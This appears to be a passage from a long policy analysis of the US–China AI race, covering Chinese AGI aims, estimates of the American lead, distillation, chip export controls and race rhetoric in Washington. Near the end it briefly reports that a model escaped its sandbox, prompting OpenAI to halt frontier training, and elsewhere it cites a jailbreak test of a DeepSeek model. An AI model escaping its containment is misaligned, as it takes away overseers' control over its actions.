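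One of these races is for efficiency. Chinese labs have fewer chips, so they favour number formats that take up less memory and designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often an American one. Chan does not think distillation fully explains their progress.

China is also competing for adoption, and its open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. It is trying to lead in embodied AI, the use of AI in robots and other machines. The Chinese robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and embodied AI is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The government is also trying to build a nearly complete domestic chip industry. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI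 chips in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia held at least 90% of that market before 2023.

The spending figures also fit Chan's view. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, similarly wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

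Beijing's chip policy may be better evidence of its aims than any speech, because it means giving up better chips. *China Bulletin* (2026), from the congressional commission on China (USCC), notes that Chinese leaders have pressed labs to use domestic hardware. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably let its labs train on the best chips available. Pushing them towards weaker ones makes more sense if the priority is a supply that no foreign government can cut off, although a government preparing for a very long race might do the same.

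American defence officials still have reason to worry, because military AI could make China much more dangerous to the United States even if China never tries to build AGI. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new Five-Year Plan prioritises a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems.

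### The case that Beijing wants the frontier

Chan attributes China's focus on applications to government priorities and to a shortage of chips and money. If Beijing prefers applications, that focus should continue even when it has plenty of chips, but if it is only adapting to the shortage, its aims could change as soon as the shortage ends.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese government has pursued applications and AGI together. On this account, frontier research gives China control over the core technology, while widespread use brings money and public support. Its evidence includes several state programmes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the Beijing city government and the science ministry. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research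 on large models and look for new paths to AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan, with subsidies for competition winners who moved there, and Shanghai started an AGI programme in April 2025.

These programmes show that parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research. The argument that the national leadership is pursuing AGI is weaker. The Jamestown Foundation treats a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint that assumed AGI ambitions, but concedes that he did not use the term. It also counts the AI+ targets as "AGI-linked", although they concern the use of devices and agents. The Five-Year Plan referred to AGI several months later, which modestly strengthens the foundation's case.

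Company leaders have been much more direct. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has described three bets on how to reach AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and other inputs as well as text. In June CNBC (2026) reported that Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, wanted to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. Graylin thinks that only one or two Chinese labs have the American mindset. Qian finds AGI ambitions at many more, but notes that some of the talk may be marketing. The head of Z.ai, for example, described his plan for AGI shortly before the company went public.

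Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and thinks many Chinese scientists mean something different by AGI. In their view, human-level intelligence has to learn from the physical world. A model predicts the result of a robot's action, the robot acts, and the actual result helps train the model. This would probably take much longer than the route American labs favour, in which AI writes the code for its own successors.

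Yet Chinese labs are also working on the American route. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organization used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Automating software work is useful to a lab whatever its leaders think about AGI, so Chinese labs could get close to self-improving AI without any national decision to pursue it.

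The Chinese models released in 2026 suggest that competition among companies can take a country close to the frontier even if its government cares more about factories. A JPMorgan analysis placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 close to American capabilities. Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips, according to Graylin, who believes the model began as the founder's side project.

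China's ambitions may also grow with success. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers found the new plan much more confident.

### Whether there is a race to win

Some critics think the idea of a race would be wrong even if both countries wanted AGI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line because each side can copy the other's discoveries. OpenAI revealed little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. By going faster,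 the leader may also speed up its rival. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or otherwise disabling it permanently.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. AI that improves itself might produce another such lead, but they doubt it because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Much of the dispute depends on whether they are right. People who believe in a decisive race often expect self-improvement to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and the Chinese government's present goals don't show whether it would.

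The race argument requires only that Chinese labs keep advancing while American labs wait, even if their goals differ from American ones. They could keep advancing simply to win customers. China's aims matter more for whether the two countries could reach an agreement. *American Affairs* calls Beijing's desire for AI leadership "beyond dispute" but argues that its measures of success differ from American ones. A government that measures success by robots and factories might give up the largest training runs without losing much, provided it trusted the other side to do the same.

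### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders have very little evidence of what China's leaders believe in private. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, gave a lecture at the Politburo's April 2025 session. Xinhua reported that he made suggestions, but not what they were. No public record shows how soon Xi expects AGI, or whether he thinks the first country to build it could dominate the others. Unreleased models and military projects are also mostly hidden.

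Public statements are unreliable because they can understate or overstate a lab's interest in AGI. Qian describes state-backed labs that justify AGI research by linking it to the AI+ policy, which makes them sound more practical than they are. Companies that need investors have an incentive to exaggerate their AGI ambitions. Open release now looks like a national strategy, but it may not have been planned as one. Graylin says the government first reprimanded DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, then changed its mind after seeing the response abroad.

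The most important unknown is what China would do with many more chips. Better-supplied Chinese labs might copy the American approach, or the government might direct the extra compute to industry. The Five-Year Plan so far calls only for studies of ultra-large clusters. A decision to build them and use them mainly for training frontier models would be stronger evidence of a race than another reference to AGI.

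### How a belief in a race can create one

Governments that cannot see a rival's intentions often prepare for the worst. The result can be a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke matching steps. Both may end up less secure, even if neither wanted a contest. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can produce this result. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, and each new round of spending seems to confirm that the race is real.

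The stag hunt shows how a mistaken belief can lead both countries to race. With the earlier payoffs and a 40% chance of catastrophe, suppose that China would hold back if the United States did, but American leaders think there is only a 40% chance that it would. For them, holding back is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.56 and racing is worth 0.4 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.68, so they race. China then gets 1.2 by racing and 0.6 by holding back, so it races too. Each country gets 1.2 instead of 3, and American leaders can point to China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

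Wrongly assuming that China is certain to race would not matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It would be a serious mistake in a stag hunt, where both sides do best if both hold back, but so would trusting a rival that was certain to race.

American controls on chips sped up a Chinese project that was already under way. In 2014, China set a goal of becoming a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. The first Trump administration later stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. The Biden administration added its export controls in 2022 and 2023. Chan says that one purpose of American controls is to keep American technology from helping China's military, but that these measures also shook the Chinese system and led policymakers to prioritise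 self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain.

There is much less evidence that American race talk has made Chinese leaders want AGI. The idea of pursuing AGI may instead be spreading through companies. CNBC reports that Chinese companies are increasingly bringing in the American vision as they hire people from Silicon Valley. If this continues, the belief that China is racing towards AGI could become more accurate than when Americans first adopted it.

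### How Beijing read the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed. The essay also warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

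China's foreign ministry replied two days later. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. The state-run Global Times was blunter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought the labs calling for a slowdown and the American officials rejecting one shared the aim of containing China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said American companies were nervous about Chinese progress and "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

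Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down, although Heath had reported in August that OpenAI had stopped frontier training. The experts quoted work on telecoms and trade, and a state newspaper chose them, so their comments are good evidence of how Beijing wanted to present the American debate, but not of what Chinese AI researchers or leaders thought of the risks. Beijing did not dismiss AI risk altogether. Castillo and Chan note that the head of China's state security ministry had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

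The suspicion of containment is still easy to understand. Amodei's proposal would have China slow down while the United States continued to restrict its chips, which would tend to keep China in second place. A company could make this proposal because it sincerely feared losing control of AI or only because it wanted to protect its lead. Xi had already objected in July to countries that put their own security first. In stag hunt terms, such an offer may not make China much more confident that the United States will hold back.

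American offers would probably be more convincing if they required the United States to give something up in a way China could verify. The United States could, for example, agree to a pause that Chinese inspectors could confirm, or ease some chip controls in return for limits on training. Either would struggle to win support in Washington. The chip controls help Americans feel safe enough to slow down, but they also make the slowdown look hostile in Beijing.

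The Chinese response left some room for talks. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher Qi quoted, accused Americans of zero-sum thinking but said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance later that month. In the remarks Xinhua published, Guo neither offered to slow Chinese development nor ruled it out.

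## How a lead over China becomes time for caution

In September, Chinese commentators objected to an American slowdown that would leave the limits on China's chips in place. Amodei had argued for combining the two well over a year earlier, in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that opponents of AI safety laws were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He wanted the country to get far enough ahead that it could accept some delay. With a two-year lead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

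Amodei saw no good options if the two countries were level. Both would keep pushing for economic and military gain, and Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China might use it to dominate them. He also said of his own plan that "it may be futile".

### What a slowdown costs

Let one month of progress mean the improvement that the leader makes in a month at full speed. If full speed is 1, then:

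lead afterwards = lead now + (leader's speed − rival's speed) × months

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and slows to half speed for a year while China continues at full speed. The United States would lose half a month of its lead each month, leaving it two months ahead at the end of the year. It would have the full year to study and secure models that would otherwise have arrived in six months. At half speed, the lead would last 16 months, while a complete pause would use it up in eight.

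Amodei's six months could likewise mean a six-month pause, a year at half speed or two years at three-quarters speed. Each would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months. In Gan's model, labs need four times the compute to go twice as fast, so a lab would have to give up three quarters of its research compute to halve its speed.

The result depends just as much on the rival. In each row below, the leader starts eight months ahead and goes at half speed for a year.

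| What the rival does | Rival's progress in the year | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 12 months | Leader 2 months ahead |
| Gets 40% of its speed from copying the leader | 9.6 months | Leader 4.4 months ahead |
| Loses the ability to copy | 7.2 months | Leader 6.8 months ahead |
| Slows to half speed too | 6 months | Leader 8 months ahead |
| Speeds up by a quarter | 15 months | Rival 1 month ahead |

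The 40% is only an illustration. When the leader slows to half speed, a rival that copies has less new material to learn from, so its own speed falls from 1 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Copying therefore means the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down, though this effect would take time to appear because the rival could still learn from models already released. For the same reason, the leader gains less by speeding up. A rival that could only copy would stay about the same distance behind however fast the leader moved.

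A rival might also choose to slow down, especially if its government cared more about using AI in factories than about having the best model. But it might see an opportunity and speed up, and then an eight-month lead would not be enough to cover a year at half speed.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates from 2026 put the US lead over China at two to eight months, and how long American labs could slow down depends heavily on where in that range the lead falls.

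*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so China looks closest just after a major release.

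Epoch AI finds a longer average lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap between open and closed models has been smaller lately. Epoch AI put it at four months, or eight points, for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a gap of five points on 1 September, which would be about two and a half months at the same rate of two points a month. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

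Comparisons of open and closed models are an imperfect guide to the gap between the two countries because they leave out closed Chinese models, which may become more important. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary.

The choice of tests can make an even larger difference. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that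 DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

CAISI used some tests that are not public, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions from those tests may end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It pointed to independent measurements in which the gap had stayed roughly constant, whereas CAISI showed it widening. However, CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which makes it harder to choose tests that favour American models.

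A small difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models can represent months of work. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. In CAISI's tests, however, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% to DeepSeek V4's 44% on a private test of converting software from one programming language to another.

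The gap also varies by skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found earlier Chinese models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A lead can therefore help with safety even if no lab slows down.

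None of these methods can measure models that labs have finished but not released. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one that came out three months earlier. If the American lab had held its model back for four months and the Chinese lab for one, the real gap between the two would be six months. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so the American lead may well be longer than public scores suggest. But Chinese labs can hold models back too, and neither government can be sure how long the lead is. Labs that went to half speed believing they were eight months ahead would expect the lead to last 16 months, but if they were really three months ahead, it would last only six.

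### How much Chinese labs copy

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, had spread from academic experiments to industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They then trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

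Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic says Chinese labs have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its controls. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs compute for its own training.

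The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The copying row in the table is based on this assumption. If they are right, an American slowdown would also delay Chinese labs, especially those that copy most.

American labs have become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts had slowed Chinese development more generally, but its account relies on anonymous sources.

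Delaying a model's release affects the lead differently from delaying training, because rivals can distil a model only once they can query it. While a lab tests a finished model in private, it loses revenue, but the country might even gain a little time on China. If the lab delays training the next model, its own progress slows and the lead usually shrinks.

### Holding a rival back with export controls

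Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. He expected that the United States would need to accelerate somewhat, but noted that going faster leaves less time to be careful.

If American labs move 25% faster for a year while China's pace stays the same, their lead grows by three months, but they have made 15 months of progress in 12. If they then pause for three months to use up the extra lead, they have made 15 months of progress in 15 months, the same as at their normal speed. Safety researchers get three months to study a stronger model, but no extra time overall. Slowing China by 25% for a year would also add three months to the lead, and American labs could use it for safety work without having sped up first.

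The United States tries to stay ahead of China mainly through export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Amodei did not expect the controls to keep every chip out of China. He said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 and that some smuggling was inevitable. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase that large is much harder to hide.

The rules have changed several times as companies found ways around them. The October 2022 controls restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it in China until new rules closed the gap in 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports to many more countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect.

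The US government also changed its rules on which chips China could buy. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Amodei had wanted to ban even the H20, because labs can use it to run models and for part of the training that teaches models to reason.

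Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. This was legal because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access. In 2025 Amodei had been less worried about rented chips than exported ones because the United States could cut off access at once. He still wanted to stop large-scale rentals eventually.

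A US Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced American chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A data centre now needs a licence to use these chips to supply "significant" compute to a company with headquarters in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

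### Whether the controls have slowed China

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and that losing all access to overseas compute could stretch this to a year or more. With a year between releases and the same improvement in each, Moonshot would progress half as fast. If every leading Chinese lab slowed this much, the United States could halve its own pace and keep its lead, or continue at full speed and extend its lead by six months each year. But this is one company's expectation about a rule that had been in force for a week, and the rule might not cut off all its access.

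Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one person familiar with the matter told reporters that the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI may already have a partial way around the shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that the company says lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size.

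Older evidence suggests that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back. Anthropic reports that Chinese executives have called it a chief constraint and blamed export controls. One said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These statements seem more informative than official Chinese claims that controls are futile, although executives who want to buy American chips also have a reason to stress how much they need them.

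The measured gap is weaker evidence of whether the controls worked, because nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have achieved without them. The controls began in 2022, yet Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at only seven months, and AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Critics can take this as proof that the controls failed. Supporters can reply that China would have caught up completely with unlimited chips, or that smuggling and rented data centres weakened the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

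The main worry about export controls is that they hasten China's self-sufficiency. Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei's. Chan testified that the controls led Beijing to push for a complete domestic supply chain, which supports part of Nvidia's argument. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have not produced enough chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

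Both sides could be right about different periods. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical years for AI would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. If so, controls give the United States time when it most needs it. If powerful AI takes much longer, the United States may have used up its influence over China's chip supply too early. Meituan trained a large model on 50,000 Huawei chips, which suggests that the Chinese alternative is already useful, though still far smaller.

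### The case for the widest possible lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios. In the one it prefers, the United States tightens its chip rules and stops most distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing. China does not match the major American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, copying, foreign data centres and looser chip rules keep Chinese labs only a few months behind, and China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does.

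Much of the case is about who should hold the power that AI brings. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to automate repression, which until now has required many people. It also cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure.

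The safety argument is close to the one Amodei made in 2025. Anthropic expects that in a neck-and-neck race, labs will release models without prudent testing and governments will avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

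Anthropic also believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. This is almost the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the leader slows down until the follower catches up. A large lead would give Washington more to offer, but Beijing would have good reason to suspect any agreement that froze the two countries in their current positions. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, as *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) makes clear. In July, the company was asking for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap.

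### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A longer lead over China would let American labs slow down, but it would not give them much reason to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, and a lab that slows down for six months to work on safety can lose customers to the other two. The labs could therefore use a two-year lead to build stronger models, just as they would use a two-month lead.

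The missile race is a discouraging precedent, since the United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was far ahead. *2028* says a long lead in AI would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for the technology, but its policy proposals are to close loopholes in the chip controls, prevent distillation and promote American AI abroad. None of them would require a lab to use the extra time for safety. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line, which makes it hard to say when the lead would be long enough to use some of it for caution.

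Amodei replies that American labs, unlike the two countries, can all be "brought under the same law". Although a lead would not by itself make the labs careful, it would weaken the objection that a safety law hands victory to China. Models of racing give this some support. In Armstrong's model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the larger its lead over the second team.

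The slowdowns of 2026 show that labs will sometimes accept delays for safety, but not that a long lead persuades them to. In August, a month after Kimi K3 had convinced many people that the American lead was almost gone, OpenAI stopped frontier training because a model had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, when Raschka's measure put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. These are only two cases, but in both a lab accepted a delay with much less than the two-year lead in Amodei's example.

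If labs will slow down only after a frightening incident, a longer lead is still useful because it gives them more time to respond. It would help less with problems that labs have to solve before an incident, and some researchers think solving those would take more years than any lead could provide. To turn a lead into regular safety work, the government would probably have to pair chip controls with limits on its own labs. BIS justified the November rule on national security grounds, and its announcement included no such limits.

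## How competition with China shapes United States policy

American officials have often cited China as a reason not to limit their own labs. This is the race argument, that a country must not slow AI development because its rival will not. Technology companies had been making it to the government for years before May 2026, when it apparently helped to delay a mild executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Three weeks later the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, again mentioning China.

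### Companies that make the argument

On 21 January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post headlined "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and sells to the military. A code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan for winning.

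Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins with this advertisement. The article draws on a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author, who traced how technology companies have used rivalry with China in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings, and what they wanted in return. Hashim edits Transformer, so the publication was reporting its own editor's research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a paper by the four, *When the chips are down*. It also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier and stronger conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

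Some companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about a scandal over its users' data, he warned them that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents said much the same about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. On a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents wrote that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked. His stated objection was that the bill covered the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

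Defence contractors used the argument to ask for money. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies gained from the government's alarm about China, but the military would probably have bought more AI anyway because the technology was improving quickly.

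OpenAI has used competition with China to argue for many kinds of government help. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The finished plan supported the first two and left out copyright. But other companies also wanted data centres and government customers, so OpenAI may not deserve much of the credit.

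*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives linked the unfettered development of AI to American values, and that some senators then did the same. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". His warning fits poorly with the race argument, because it treats China as the stricter regulator.

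This kind of evidence shows who made the argument and who profited from it, but not what officials would have decided if the companies had said nothing.

### Officials' own reasons

Officials also had security reasons for worrying about China. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on the idea of an "AI cold war" and found that security concerns largely drive it. State actors and policy commentators see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Critics cited in the review say the idea promotes the commercial interests of technology companies and defence contractors. Both accounts could be right, since companies can profit from genuine security concerns.

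The Biden administration seems to have believed what it said about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who recalled that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The officials also worried about misinformation and job losses, but said they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

The export controls of October 2022 also hurt a powerful American company. Nvidia lost sales and has called such controls "misguided", so lobbying by chip makers cannot explain them. Transformer traces the controls partly to the National Security Commission on AI, an official body that in 2021 recommended tighter limits on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. But government and industry were hard to separate even there, since Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired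 the commission and many of its members came from industry.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials began to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could dominate the others permanently. Research institutes helped spread these ideas. Two of them, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

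Trump's advisers were just as concerned about the rivalry but drew different conclusions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips and software. On that view, selling chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on the United States, whereas someone who expects AGI within a few years would see the same sale as helping a dangerous rival.

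The two administrations also differed on safety rules. Biden's officials were preoccupied with China but still required AI companies to report basic safety information. So a government can take the rivalry very seriously and still impose rules on labs.

### Statements and legal acts

Many of the best-known American statements about the race changed no law. Arbel and Tokson quote several of them.

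| Speaker or document | Words | Legal or budgetary act |
|---|---|---|
| Vice President JD Vance | After a pause, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is China) | None |
| Senator Ted Cruz, on a May 2025 hearing | The way to beat China is through innovation, not "European style regulations" | None from the hearing itself |
| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI | The plan bound no company, but Trump signed three related orders the same day |
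| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, early 2026 | "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" | An order to integrate AI into a variety of military systems |

The main legal change came before all of these. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety reporting, as the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised. A few days later he told federal officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, and Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can't have caused a decision that was promised the year before, so the race argument here looks like a justification that came afterwards, as Edelman suspected of American race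 talk in general.

The Action Plan directed agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data-centre projects, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI. Trump signed three executive orders with it, covering data-centre permits, exports of American AI, and political bias in models the government buys. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance, a change with no obvious connection to competition with China.

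The plan has no legal force, but its wording may have had an effect abroad. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes how American race talk could weaken restraint in China.

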